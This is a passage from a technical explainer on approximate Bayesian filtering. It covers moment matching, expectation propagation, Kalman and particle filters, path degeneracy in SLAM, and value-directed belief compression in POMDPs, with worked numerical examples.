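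Keeping more moments can recover some of what the Gaussian loses. In the two-peak example, the average of x⁴ is 138 under the true belief and 300 under the Gaussian, so an agent that also stored this number could tell the two apart. Zhao and Sarmavuori (2023), in *Stochastic Filtering with Moment Representation*, built a filter that works this way and proved that, at any given step, its moments converge to the true ones as it keeps more of them. When given about the same computing time, their filter was a few orders of magnitude more accurate than a particle filter, which represents the belief by weighted samples. But the number of moments grows quickly with the number of variables. By their formula, a belief about ten variables needs 92,378 moments to cover every product of up to nine factors.

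### Why the order of the data matters

Minka's test problem involves a sensor that sometimes reports irrelevant clutter. In a one-dimensional version, half the readings measure the quantity of interest, x, with a noise variance of 1. The other half are clutter, centred on 0 with a variance of 10. Each unlabelled reading could be of either kind, so after n readings the exact belief is a mixture of 2ⁿ Gaussians.

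An agent using assumed-density filtering keeps only one Gaussian. For each reading, it calculates the probability r that the reading is genuine, then moves its mean by r times the distance it would move if it were sure the reading was genuine. This probability depends on the agent's current estimate, and therefore on which readings came earlier.

Suppose the agent starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and the two readings are 2 and 6. If 2 comes first, the agent gives it a 27 per cent chance of being genuine, gives the 6 a 64 per cent chance, and finishes with a mean of 4.01. If 6 comes first, the agent gives it a 61 per cent chance, gives the 2 a 35 per cent chance, and finishes with a mean of 3.08. The exact mean is 3.45 in either order.

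*Expectation propagation*, Minka's remedy, starts from a different view of the same calculation. Dividing the new Gaussian belief by the old one gives a Gaussian-shaped factor that stands in for the observation. The belief is then the prior multiplied by one such factor per observation, and a product has no order. The agent can therefore go back to any observation and do the following:

1. Divide the observation's factor out of the current belief.
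2. Update what remains on the original observation, exactly.
3. Compress the result to a Gaussian.
4. Divide again to get an improved factor for that observation.

In the example, the agent would reconsider the 2 in light of the 6, whichever came first. It repeats this for every observation until the factors stop changing, typically after four or five passes. The first pass matches assumed-density filtering. In Minka's tests on mixture problems, the refined answers were clearly more accurate than those of other methods that used a similar amount of computation.

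The drawback is that the agent has to keep every observation in memory. It also has to store a factor for each one, as *Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2014) describes. *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (2015) reduces the memory needed for factors by sharing a single factor, or a few, among all the observations. The agent still has to keep the observations themselves, since step 2 needs the original reading.

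Revisiting doesn't help when no Gaussian fits. In an atypical run with 20 readings, the exact belief had three peaks. Ordinary expectation propagation failed to converge, and a restricted version converged to a Gaussian on only one of the peaks. Minka found that failure to converge usually meant the chosen family fit the exact belief poorly, and advised reconsidering the family before trying other ways to force convergence. According to *Conditional Expectation Propagation* (2019), expectation propagation often converges quickly but isn't guaranteed to converge.

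### What is proved about long runs

The most widely used Gaussian filters are variants of the *Kalman filter*, which computes the exact belief when the dynamics and the sensor are linear and all noise is Gaussian. When the dynamics or the sensor is nonlinear, the *extended Kalman filter* replaces each nonlinear function with its tangent line at the current estimate. In the squared-position example, the reading would not change the belief, because the estimate is 0 and x² is flat there.

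Karvonen, Bonnabel and colleagues (2018) proved in *On Stability of a Class of Filters for Non-Linear Stochastic Systems* that the estimate's average squared error stays bounded for a large class of such filters, including the extended Kalman filter and Gaussian assumed-density filters. In the discrete-time proof, the dynamics may enlarge an existing error at each step, and the next reading then removes part of it. If the combined factor always stays below some fixed number less than one, old errors shrink geometrically. For example, if the dynamics multiply errors by at most 1.2 and each reading leaves at most 60 per cent of the error, the combined factor is at most 0.72. The long-run average squared error is then at most 1/(1 − 0.72²), or about 2.1, times the most that noise and approximation can add in one step.

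The conditions require that the readings be linear in the state, which excludes the squared-position sensor, and that the variances the filter computes stay bounded. The shrinking must also hold at every step and for every possible state, and some stable Kalman filters for linear systems do not meet this last condition. Karvonen and colleagues call their assumptions "extremely restrictive", but they know of no weaker ones that an engineer could verify before running the filter. The assumptions hold for systems whose trajectories move closer together and whose readings cover every variable. For some other systems, engineers can meet them by inflating the filter's variances.

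This theorem limits the distance between the estimate and the true state, but it doesn't show that the belief as a whole is right. The proof holds for almost any bounded variances, so a filter can satisfy it even when its estimate of its own uncertainty is wrong. In the two-peak example, the agent's belief is highest where the object almost certainly isn't. Nothing has gone wrong by the theorem's measure, though, because the agent's mean of 0 equals the exact mean and its distance from the object stays at about 3. Zhao and Sarmavuori point out more generally that a Gaussian approximation cannot converge to a belief that isn't Gaussian.

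Two results from 2026 do cover the whole belief. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* analyses a filter for physical simulations that stores a variance for each variable but takes the correlations from a fixed pattern. The analysis assumes that one exact step turns a divergence of D into at most ρD, with ρ below one, and that compression then adds at most C₀ times the local error. The accumulated divergence therefore never exceeds

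largest local error × C₀/(1 − ρ)

The local error has two parts. One comes from lost correlations and shrinks with the square of the time step. The other comes from a shortcut in the variance formula that makes the stored variances slightly too small, and it remains however short the steps are. But the exact belief in this analysis is itself Gaussian, so it has no separate peaks to lose.

Del Moral and Gerber (2026), in *A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations*, derive stability from conditions on the model instead of assuming it. They measure error by total variation. If no step adds more than Δ, the error at every later time is at most

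C × Δ × ln(1 + 1/Δ)

where C is a constant of at least one that doesn't depend on the approximation. The logarithm costs little. Reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the expression after C from 0.046 to 0.007. The dynamics need not forget anything, because the readings keep the belief confined to states that fit them.

One application is a Kalman filter that makes its linear approximation around the state that best fits the newest reading, rather than around its current estimate. The approximation is least accurate far from that state, but the errors there matter little because the reading makes distant states improbable. Del Moral and Gerber prove that this filter's whole belief stays close to the exact one at all times if the dynamics are nearly linear, the readings are linear and determine every variable, and successive readings never depart from the predicted motion by more than a fixed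 distance. Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any such limit, so for data that the model generates, the last condition holds only over a finite period.

The requirement that the readings determine every variable can also be hard to meet in practice. In a model of a laboratory helicopter, the sensors measured two angles but not how fast they were changing, so the general theory didn't apply. Del Moral and Gerber added the differences between successive readings as estimates of the two speeds, which meant computing each belief one step late.

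None of this helps when a belief has well-separated peaks. In the example with peaks at −3 and +3, a single compression produces a total variation of 0.41, so the upper bound is at least 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. Such a guarantee is useful only when every updated belief is already close to Gaussian.

### A robot that becomes too sure of its map

In *simultaneous localisation and mapping*, a robot estimates its own position and the positions of fixed landmarks at the same time. Because the landmarks do not move, errors in the map do not fade by themselves. The robot measures landmarks only relative to itself, so rotating the robot and the whole map together by ten degrees would leave every reading unchanged. The robot therefore cannot learn its absolute orientation from these readings, and they would never make a correct filter more certain of it.

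When a stationary robot observes a new landmark several times, the extended Kalman filter's variance for the robot's orientation falls, even though the observations contain no information about which way the robot is facing. According to Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, Julier and Uhlmann were the first to draw attention to this.

The false information arises because the filter draws a new straight line each time its estimate moves, but keeps links calculated from the old one. Suppose the filter places the landmark 10 metres ahead. Rotating the robot and the map together by 0.01 radians moves the landmark 0.100 metres sideways, and the filter stores this link between the orientation error and the landmark's position error. A noisy reading then moves the estimated landmark out to 10.5 metres. By the new line drawn there, the landmark would have to move 0.105 metres for the same rotation to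 leave the reading unchanged, but the stored link still gives 0.100. Because of this 5-millimetre difference, the next reading appears to depend slightly on absolute orientation, and the filter reduces its orientation variance. This happens again whenever the estimate moves.

Barrau and Bonnabel (2015), in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, note that the problem disappears if the filter draws its lines at the true positions, which a robot doesn't know. They instead describe the errors in coordinates in which a rotation of the whole map looks the same at every estimate. The old and new lines are then consistent about what cannot be learned from the readings. They proved that this prevents the false gain in certainty when a robot maps point landmarks in two dimensions, and illustrated the result with simulations.

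*Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) later reported 1,000 simulated runs in which a robot drove round a loop and could measure landmarks up to 5 metres away. The test compared the actual squared errors with those implied by each filter's own variances, scaled so that a ratio above 1 means overconfidence. The standard filter was overconfident about the robot's position and heading. The two best ratios came from the corrected version and iSAM, a method that keeps the past positions and re-estimates them together. Two other modified filters became slightly worse after the robot's first loop. The standard filter's estimates were also less accurate, because a filter's variances help determine how far its estimate moves in response to a reading.

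That makes overconfidence hard to undo. Suppose a filter should have a variance of 1 but has computed 0.1. When a reading with a noise variance of 1 arrives, the filter's estimate should move halfway towards it, but it moves only 9 per cent of the way. Later evidence still moves the estimate in the right direction, but the filter gives it too little weight.

This damage differs from the loss of peaks. Moment matching stores the full variance of the updated belief, so in the two-peak example it left the agent too uncertain. The mapping error arises before moment matching, in the update itself, which adds information that the readings did not contain and so makes the agent too sure. *Improvement of Robot's Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Using an Effective Transformation* (2026) again attributes the excessively small variances to linearisation, and looks for a transformation that makes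 the model linear.

### Keeping several Gaussians

To preserve multiple peaks, an agent can store a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of several Gaussians. Two components would represent the belief at −3 and +3 exactly, and both would remain after the squared reading. But in Minka's clutter problem, each reading doubles the number of components, so the agent has to limit their number by merging or deleting some.

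Merging applies moment matching to two components and leaves the others alone. The merged component takes their combined weight, their average mean and a variance that includes the gap between them. If the components have shares α₁ and α₂ of the pair's weight, variances v₁ and v₂, and a merged variance v, the divergence this adds is at most

pair's total weight × ½ (ln v − α₁ ln v₁ − α₂ ln v₂)

Suppose a belief has a peak at −3 with weight 0.5 and peaks at 3 and 4 with weight 0.25 each, all with variance 1, and the agent can keep only two peaks. Merging the peaks at 3 and 4 gives a variance of 1.25 and adds at most 0.06 nats of error. Merging the peaks at −3 and 3 would give a variance of 9 and an upper bound of 0.82 nats, so the agent should merge the close pair.

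The comparison has to include every variable that affects the future. Two hypotheses may put a car at the same point on a road but with headings two degrees apart. On a map of positions they look identical, but after a kilometre they are 35 metres apart.

Merging also loses track of which readings each hypothesis relied on. In the clutter problem, each component corresponds to one guess about which readings were genuine. If the agent later learns that a reading was clutter, it can delete every component that relied on it, as long as those components are still separate. Once it has merged them with components that rejected the reading, it can no longer remove the reading's influence.

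Deleting the components with the smallest weights is simpler but riskier. Suppose the agent drops a hypothesis with a probability of 1 per cent, and later evidence favours that hypothesis by 1,000 to 1. Its probability should now be 91 per cent, but the agent no longer considers it. An agent that writes down only its best guess takes the same risk at every step.

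## Samples that lose their ancestry

A *particle filter* stores a belief as a set of weighted samples, or particles, each a complete guess at the hidden state. The set can take any shape, so it can represent a belief with peaks at −3 and +3, which a single Gaussian cannot. About half of the particles lie near each peak, and both groups survive the squared reading. The compression comes from the limited number of particles. A hypothesis stays in the belief only while at least one particle represents it, and chance alone can remove the last one.

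### The bootstrap filter

Gordon and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the *bootstrap filter*, in 1993. The agent starts with N particles chosen at random from its initial belief. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, describe what follows as a loop of three operations:

1. *Resample.* Draw N particles from the current set with replacement, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. Heavy particles tend to get several copies, and light ones tend to disappear.
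2. *Move.* Send each copy to a new state at random, using the model of how the world changes.
3. *Weight.* Give each particle a weight proportional to the chance that its state would have produced the new observation, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

In the road example, suppose 500 of 1,000 particles represent a congested road and 500 a clear one. A "slow" report gives each congested particle three times the weight of a clear one, so the congested particles hold 75 per cent of the total weight. Resampling then picks about 750 of them. In the next move, a fifth of the particles switch condition, which leaves about 650 congested, in line with the exact belief of 0.65.

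The local error is the random variation in these counts. The number of congested particles after resampling has a standard deviation of about 14, or 1.4 percentage points. Using four times as many particles would halve the standard deviation in percentage points. KL divergence is a poor measure of this error. For a continuous state it is always infinite, because the samples give zero probability to every value between them. Theorems about particle filters therefore usually concern the error in averages, such as a mean or the probability of an event.

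### Why the agent has to resample

An agent could skip resampling and let each particle's weight accumulate across observations. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the road is congested or clear at each step, and the sensor reports "slow" ten times in a row. Each step multiplies a particle's weight by 0.9 if its sampled state is congested and by 0.3 if it is clear. After ten steps, the few particles whose states were congested almost every time hold most of the weight. A particle's early states still affect its weight, even though they are irrelevant to the road's present condition.

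This is *weight degeneracy*. The usual measure of it is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Ten particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the squared weights add up to 0.829 and the effective sample size is 1.2. In the coin-toss example, each report multiplies the effective sample size by about 0.8, which is the square of the average factor (0.6² = 0.36) divided by the average squared factor (0.45). After ten reports, 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of only about 110. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019) note in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* that without resampling, the variance of the filter's estimates grows exponentially with the length of the run in most cases.

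Resampling resets every weight to 1/N. In the ten-particle case, the heavy particle gets about nine copies, and each light one has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The copies start out identical, but the next move scatters them, so the agent again has varied guesses about the present.

### How the survivors come to share one ancestor

The move changes a particle's current state but not its past states. If each particle also carries a record of the states it has passed through, nine copies of one particle share the same history up to the point of copying, however far apart they move later. Further resampling can only remove histories. The result is *path degeneracy*, in which all surviving particles trace back to a single ancestor.

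Resampling loses histories faster when the weights are uneven, but it also loses them when the weights are equal. Suppose 100 particles have equal weight and the agent uses *multinomial* resampling, which makes 100 independent draws. The chance that every draw misses a given particle is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. On average, more than a third of the histories therefore disappear at the first step, even though they all fit the observations equally well.

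To see how long the rest last, follow two present-day particles backwards. They came from the same parent with probability 1/100. With k separate lines of descent there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, so the average wait for the next merger is 200/[k(k − 1)] steps. Adding up the waits from 100 lines down to one gives

200 × (1 − 1/100) = 198 steps

| Separate ancestors left | Average steps back |
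|---|---|
| 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 38 |
| 2 | 98 |
| 1 | 198 |

The calculation assumes that lines merge one pair at a time. This is inaccurate over the first few steps back, when many pairs merge at once, but those steps make up little of the total. About half of the total is the wait for the last two lines to merge.

With unequal weights, two particles both descend from parent i with probability wᵢ², so their chance of sharing a parent is the sum of the squared weights, which equals one over the effective sample size. If the observations typically leave 100 particles with an effective sample size of 20, all 100 share an ancestor after about 40 steps instead of 198.

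Koskela and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. As the total number of particles N grows, the family tree of a fixed number of them approaches the *Kingman coalescent*, a model that population geneticists have long used for the ancestry of genes. In this model, every pair of lines merges independently at rate one, where one unit of time is the number of steps it takes for the pair-merger probabilities to add up to one. The number of steps back to a common ancestor therefore grows in proportion to N, so twice as many particles preserve the past for about twice as long. The proof needs strong conditions on the model, but the predicted scaling also held in a simulation that didn't meet them.

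Engineers often prefer resampling schemes that are less random than independent draws. In *systematic resampling*, a particle that should get 2.3 copies on average gets either two or three. If the weights are exactly equal, every particle gets one copy and, as Jacob and colleagues point out, no history is lost. But useful observations make the weights unequal. Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* that family trees under systematic resampling and several similar schemes also approach the Kingman coalescent. Their main condition is that mergers of three lines at once become rare compared with mergers of two. Less random schemes can therefore slow the loss of histories without changing the tree's form in the limit.

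Another option is to resample less often, for example only when the effective sample size falls below half of N. This preserves more histories but lets the weights become more uneven between resamplings. Koskela and colleagues see their theorem as a way to choose the balance, because it predicts path degeneracy before the filter runs.

Lost ancestry does have one benefit, which is that the surviving histories take up little memory. They form a tree with a single trunk for the distant past and a bushy crown for the last few hundred steps. Jacob and colleagues proved that after T steps the tree has on average at most

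T + C × N ln N

nodes, where C depends on neither N nor T. For equal weights, the coalescent calculation suggests a C of about 2. With 1,000 particles and 10,000 steps, the tree then needs at most about 24,000 entries, compared with 10 million for every particle ever generated. The proof assumes that no state makes an observation arbitrarily likely or unlikely, which rules out even a simple linear system with Gaussian noise, though in experiments the result seemed to hold more widely. The part of the bound that comes from T is the trunk, where the agent has kept exactly one guess about each past moment.

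### The present can stay accurate while the past does not

Whether this matters depends on whether the question is about the present state or the whole path. According to Jacob and colleagues, the filter's error about the present state stays constant over time under mild conditions. Its error about the whole path typically grows at least with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long has at least four times the error.

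Mixing explains the difference. The road's mixing rate is 0.4, so the chance that a particle's current condition still depends on its condition 20 steps ago is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A common ancestor 198 steps back therefore does almost no harm to the belief about today's traffic.

But 100 particles probably all share one ancestor from 300 steps ago, so if the agent is asked whether the road was congested then, it gives a probability of zero or one, even if the correct figure is 0.6. Any total over the run, such as the number of times the road has changed condition, has the same problem, because most of the total comes from the part of the history where only one version is left.

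### Facts that never change

An agent may want to estimate a constant, such as a sensor's fixed bias. The obvious way is to give each particle its own guess at the value. The particle's other variables change at each step, but its guess does not, so the number of distinct guesses can only fall. If the agent starts with 100 different guesses and equal weights, it has one left after about 198 steps on average.

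The loss can also make an agent certain without evidence. Suppose half of 100 particles represent a distant bridge as open and half as closed, and no observation bears on the bridge. The correct belief stays at 50 per cent. In the filter, the split drifts at random with each resampling until all the particles agree, which takes about 139 steps on average when the weights are equal. If observations about something else, such as the agent's own position, keep the effective sample size at 20, it takes about 28 steps. The agent is then certain about the bridge, and half the time it is wrong. A later report that contradicts the agent's belief has no effect, because no particle that agrees with the report remains to gain weight.

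Using more particles delays this loss of variety in proportion to their number. Adding small random changes to the constant would restore variety, but the agent would then treat the constant as drifting and gradually discount old evidence that is still valid.

### Robots that carry a map in every particle

Robot mapping combines these problems because the landmarks are static and their estimated positions depend on the robot's path. In the mapping method *FastSLAM*, each particle holds one possible path and its own map. If the path were known exactly, errors in different landmarks would be independent, so each particle needs only one small Gaussian per landmark. This avoids the large table of correlations in Kalman-filter mapping. However, the agent's uncertainty about the overall shape of the map is then represented mainly by differences between particles, which resampling removes.

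The estimates can still be accurate. FastSLAM's designers tested it with 100 particles on data from a car that drove more than 4 kilometres through a park in Sydney. Its average position error was just over 4 metres, whereas dead reckoning from the car's own motion sensors was more than 100 metres out after half an hour. They also proved that a later version, FastSLAM 2.0, converges on average to the correct map with a single particle, provided that the system is linear with Gaussian noise, the position of one landmark is known and all the others are observed infinitely often. Because a single particle holds only one path, the proof covers the map's accuracy but not the filter's ability to estimate its own error.

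Bailey, Nieto and Nebot tested the second property in *Consistency of the FastSLAM Algorithm* (2006). They found that FastSLAM could give realistic uncertainties in the short term but always became overconfident in the long term, regardless of the number of particles or the density of landmarks. Both factors did affect the accuracy of the average estimate, which could be good in practice with enough particles. They compared the algorithm to a local search, which improves on its existing guesses but can't explore widely enough to represent the full range of possibilities.

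Their result is unsurprising given the coalescent arithmetic. A robot that returns to its starting point after 1,000 steps can use the old landmarks to correct the drift in its path, but only by choosing among particles with different early paths. If the effective sample size is a fifth of N, the particles' most recent common ancestor lies, on average, about 2N/5 steps back. The robot would need about 2,500 particles just to put that average at the start of the loop, and twice as many for a loop twice as long.

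*The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026) likens this collapse to the overconfidence of the extended Kalman filter. The symptoms are similar, but the Kalman filter draws false information from its linear approximation, while FastSLAM loses hypotheses by chance. The paper mentions two partial remedies. FastSLAM 2.0 uses the newest reading when it moves the particles, so they end up in more plausible places and have more even weights. *GMapping* refines this method and resamples only when necessary. Raising the effective sample size from 20 to 50 out of 100 would lengthen the time to a common ancestor from about 40 steps to about 99. Both methods still only filter forwards, and *The SLAM Confidence Trap* describes their inability to correct past states as a fundamental limitation.

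### Going back over the record

To restore lost histories, an agent has to keep even the particles that left no descendants. In *backward sampling*, it stores all the weighted particles from every step. After the forward pass, it picks a final state and works backwards, choosing a new ancestor at each step from all the particles stored for that time. The probability of choosing a particle is proportional to its stored weight multiplied by the chance of moving from its state to the state just chosen.

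Suppose the particles stored for an early step gave congestion 75 per cent of the weight, but the single ancestor of all the survivors had a clear road. Any path traced back from the survivors then has a clear road at that step. With backward sampling, if the road was congested one step later, the congested particles have a total weight of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and the clear ones 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The agent therefore chooses congestion 92 per cent of the time, which is the correct proportion given the stored weights and the later congestion.

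This takes extra memory. It also takes extra time, because the agent has to compare every stored particle with the chosen state at each step of each path. The agent also needs a formula for the probability of moving between any two states. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Time-Discretised Markov Jump Processes via Exchangeable Particle Gibbs* (Yang, Chapman and Sherlock, 2026) covers epidemic models for which that probability can be hard or prohibitively slow to compute, even though simulating a move is easy.

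Their method is a form of *particle Gibbs*, which takes static parameters out of the particles. The computer fixes the parameters, runs a particle filter over the whole record while keeping one reference path from the previous round, and picks a new path from the result. It then draws new parameters given that path, and repeats. A parameter value that disappears in one round can come back in the next. But path degeneracy still slows the process, because new paths tend to merge with the reference path when traced backwards, so the early part of the path hardly changes from round to round.

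Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by generating new paths that resemble the reference path, which gives the new paths more competitive weights and doesn't require the transition formula. For an epidemic in four connected regions, their version was more than ten times as efficient as standard particle Gibbs and cut the computation from weeks to hours. In their simulations, it also helped much more than backward sampling, and combining the two was most efficient where the formula was available. All of these methods process the observations many times, so they are better suited to analyzing a finished record than to guiding an agent that must act at every step.

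Particle smoothing applies the same idea to maps. *Rao-Blackwellized Particle Smoothing for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2023) estimates the whole path and the static map together, reselecting ancestors in a way equivalent to backward simulation. Changing an ancestor is harder here than on the road because the map links early and late readings, so a substitute early path has to fit the later readings as well as the robot's next position.

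Beevers and Huang (2007) proposed a compromise for a robot that has to map as it goes. Their filter uses later readings to revise only the last few positions in each particle's path. One version perturbs these positions at random, and the other redraws the whole recent stretch. Both made the filter's uncertainties significantly more realistic than those of FastSLAM 2.0 and reduced degeneracy, but redrawing the whole stretch helped more. Because the filter revises a fixed number of recent positions, the work per step stays limited, but older mistakes remain in the path.

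### Collapse in a single update

Path degeneracy builds up over many steps, but a belief about many variables can collapse at the first observation. Suppose an agent tracks d independent roads, each congested or clear with equal probability, and a separate sensor on each road reports "slow". Each particle is a guess about all d roads, and its weight is the product of d factors, each either 0.9 or 0.3. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for ten successive reports, except that all d factors arrive at once, so the effective sample size is about N × 0.8ᵈ.

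| Roads with a sensor | Particles needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 125 |
| 10 | 930 |
| 50 | 7 million |
| 100 | 490 billion |

*A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* (Beskos, Crisan and colleagues, 2014) describes the general case in the same terms. When the information in each observation increases with the number of variables, d, the number of particles often has to grow like κᵈ, for some κ greater than one. In the road example, κ is 1.25. The amount of information matters more than the number of variables. If only three of the 100 roads had sensors, 1,000 particles would still have an effective sample size of about 510. Fast mixing doesn't prevent this collapse, because it damages the belief about the present within a single update.

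Beskos and colleagues' remedy, the *space-time particle filter*, brings in the variables one at a time. For the roads, the agent would guess the first road's condition, weight the guesses by the first sensor's reading, resample, and then extend the remaining guesses to the second road. Each weighting then uses at most one reading. The full method runs N such inner filters in parallel and weights each one by how well its particles predicted the readings. In two simple models, it stayed stable with computation proportional to d². Beskos and colleagues expect that figure to be optimistic for other models but conjecture that the computation required is polynomial in d.

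However, resampling after every road reintroduces path degeneracy within a single time step. If an inner filter has 100 particles and an effective sample size of 80 after each road, the coalescent calculation implies that only one or two distinct guesses about the first road remain by the time the agent reaches the hundredth. Beskos and colleagues therefore expect the basic method to be useful when there are too many variables for a standard filter, but not overly many. The number of particles in each inner filter could grow with d², or extra random moves could restore variety after each resampling, but both require more computation.

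None of this is necessary if the roads really are independent, since 125 particles for each road would be enough. *Factored Particles for Scalable Monitoring* (Ng, Peshkin and Pfeffer, 2002) extends that idea to variables that interact weakly. Its filter keeps a factored belief, like Boyen and Koller's, but represents each group of variables with samples instead of a full table of probabilities. At each step the agent splits its complete particles into one list per group, joins the lists by combining entries from different particles, then moves and weights the results as usual.

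Joining the lists makes better use of a small sample. Suppose each of 100 particles has a 10 per cent chance of being right about one junction and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of being right about another. There is a 37 per cent chance that no particle is right about both. If ten particles are right about the first junction and ten about the second, joining the lists gives 10,000 combinations, of which 100 are right about both, even if none of the original particles was.

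The join also breaks any real connection between the groups. In the earlier example, where exactly one of two bridges is closed, it adds combinations with both open or both closed, which the agent had already ruled out. Ng and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for less random variation. In their experiments, factored particles consistently did better than an ordinary particle filter, and on large systems they also did better than Boyen and Koller's method, which has to store every group's distribution in full. Because the join can be very large, one version of the algorithm only samples from it. Joining can pair existing values in new ways, but it can't bring back a value that has disappeared from every list, so a static variable can still permanently lose values.

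*Local particle filters* also divide up the state, usually by location. The agent weights and resamples each region's particles using only nearby readings, so an informative sensor at one end of a city doesn't eliminate good guesses about the other end. This avoids multiplying many weights together, but neighbouring regions can end up with values from different particles that don't fit together. According to Beskos and colleagues, the bias from one approximate split of this kind is hard to quantify and varies with a variable's position. Adding particles doesn't remove this bias, whereas the error of the space-time filter disappears as the number of inner filters grows.

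## Small belief errors that change decisions

The previous sections were about how far an agent's belief strays from the exact one, but an agent usually keeps a belief in order to choose actions. A large error can leave every choice unchanged, while a small one can make the agent lose a lot of reward. Poupart and Boutilier's *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013, originally 2000) therefore proposed choosing what to drop by how much reward the agent would lose.

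### Decision problems and their value functions

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) adds actions and rewards to the hidden-state models from the earlier sections. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, how each action changes the state, how likely each observation is, and the reward in each state. The robot's problem in the four-square corridor is a small POMDP.

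The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is called the *discount factor*. Earlier sections used γ for the mixing rate, which this section calls η. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. If no single reward exceeds R_max, the total cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ), which is 100 R_max when γ = 0.99.

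The *value function* V(b) gives the highest expected total that the agent can achieve from belief b. For a finite number of steps, it has a simple form. Take every conditional plan of the kind "do this, then do that if the sensor reads high". Each plan has a value α(s) for each starting state s, and its value under a belief is the average of these, so

V(b) = max over plans α of Σₛ b(s) α(s)

The agent takes the first action of the plan with the highest average value. A compression step can therefore change the belief a lot without immediately making the agent's decision worse, as long as the same plan still has the highest average value.

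### A factory with two correlations

Poupart and Boutilier illustrate this with a factory in which one machine, M, stamps four parts. If M is faulty, parts P1 and P2 each come out faulty with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.1. P3 and P4 are less sensitive, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. The agent then decides what to do with the parts, without having inspected anything:

- Processing P1 earns 8 if it is sound and nothing if it is faulty, while rejecting it earns 4. The same goes for P2.
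- P3 and P4 go through together. Processing them earns 16 if both are sound and 8 if one is faulty, but costs 2,000 if both are. Rejecting them earns 3.3.

Suppose M is faulty with probability 0.5. All four parts are then correlated, because each is evidence about M. The table shows what happens if the agent treats the two parts in a pair as independent.

| | P1 and P2 | P3 and P4 |
|---|---|---|
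| True probability that both are faulty | 0.325 | 0.00625 |
| Probability if treated as independent | 0.2025 | 0.005625 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.127 | 0.00004 |
| Expected reward lost | 0 | 1.0 |

Dropping the first correlation causes over 3,000 times as much divergence, but it is harmless because the agent decides on P1 and P2 separately, and each is still faulty with probability 0.45. Processing either earns 4.4 on average, which is more than 4.

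The second correlation is tiny, but the decision on P3 and P4 depends on it. Processing them is worth 2.3 on average, so the agent should reject them, which is worth 3.3. Without the correlation, a double fault looks slightly less likely and processing appears to be worth 3.55. The agent therefore processes the parts and gets 1.0 less on average than it would by rejecting them.

An agent that could keep only one of these two links and wanted the smallest divergence would keep the P1–P2 link, which is the wrong choice. Keeping that link leaves a total divergence of 0.43 nats across all the variables, compared with 0.56 for keeping the P3–P4 link. Keeping the P1–P2 link also gives the smaller distance on two other common measures.

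Poupart and Boutilier repeated the test with 1,000 random starting beliefs. Keeping only the P1–P2 link led to a wrong action for 520 of them, with an average loss of 0.69. However, the mistake occurs only when the probability that M is faulty is between about 0.44 and 0.52. The random beliefs were therefore probably concentrated near 0.5, and a wider spread would have produced fewer mistakes.

Dropping the correlation between P1 and P2 is harmless only in this problem. Suppose the agent could see that P1 was faulty before deciding on P2. The probability that P2 is faulty should rise from 0.45 to 0.72, and the agent should reject P2, which earns 4. An agent that had dropped the correlation would still process P2 and earn only 2.2 on average.

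### Choosing what to drop by its cost

The method starts from a solved POMDP, so the plans and their values are known. For each plan, it finds the *switch set*, which contains every plan that could rank first after compression if the original plan ranked first before. If the set contains only the original plan, the compression is safe. Otherwise, the possible loss is the largest difference in value between the original plan and any plan in the set.

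Finding the exact switch set is hard for factored beliefs because multiplying separate probabilities is nonlinear. Poupart and Boutilier instead solve easier linear problems that give a somewhat larger set. The guarantee still holds but can be looser than necessary.

The search for which correlations to keep starts by treating all variables as independent. It then repeatedly adds the correlation that most reduces the possible loss, until no harmful switch remains or the belief reaches its size limit. The agent can use a different compression for each plan, since it knows which plan it is following.

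In the factory, the search kept the link between M and P3 until the machine had stamped P4, and after that it kept only the link between P3 and P4. The agent needs the first link to work out the second. The agent still acts optimally even though no stored table covers more than two variables.

Compression happens at every step, so the losses can add up. If one compression can cost at most B, the discounted total over an unlimited run is at most

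B + γB + γ²B + … = B/(1 − γ)

This bound resembles the ε/η ceiling on divergence, but it limits the total loss only because the discount factor makes later losses count for less. It therefore doesn't require old errors to fade.

B can be very pessimistic. If the agent drops the P3–P4 link, the simplest version of the calculation allows for a loss of 2,003.3, the difference between rejecting and processing two parts that are certainly faulty. But an agent that was certain both parts were faulty would never process them. A tighter version considers only beliefs under which the original plan is best. It also tracks the action sequences that repeated compression could produce, because an agent that switches to a worse plan may switch again before completing it.

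Their follow-up, *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013, originally 2001), tested the approach on three problems with 32 to 128 states. On the widget-manufacturing problem, repeated compression reduced expected reward by about 0.05, averaged over 5,000 random starting beliefs. The guaranteed limit on this loss was 8.38, about 160 times as much. All the searches in the comparison used the value function, so the results don't show how much worse a search based on KL divergence would have done.

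The follow-up also sped up the search by treating beliefs as points in space. Factoring can move a belief only in certain directions. If the difference in value between two plans doesn't change in those directions, compression cannot cause a switch between them. On the smallest problem, which took 47 seconds to solve, checking for this cut one version of the search from 1,019 seconds to 30. The loss bounds became looser, but Poupart and Boutilier found the resulting decisions were about as good.

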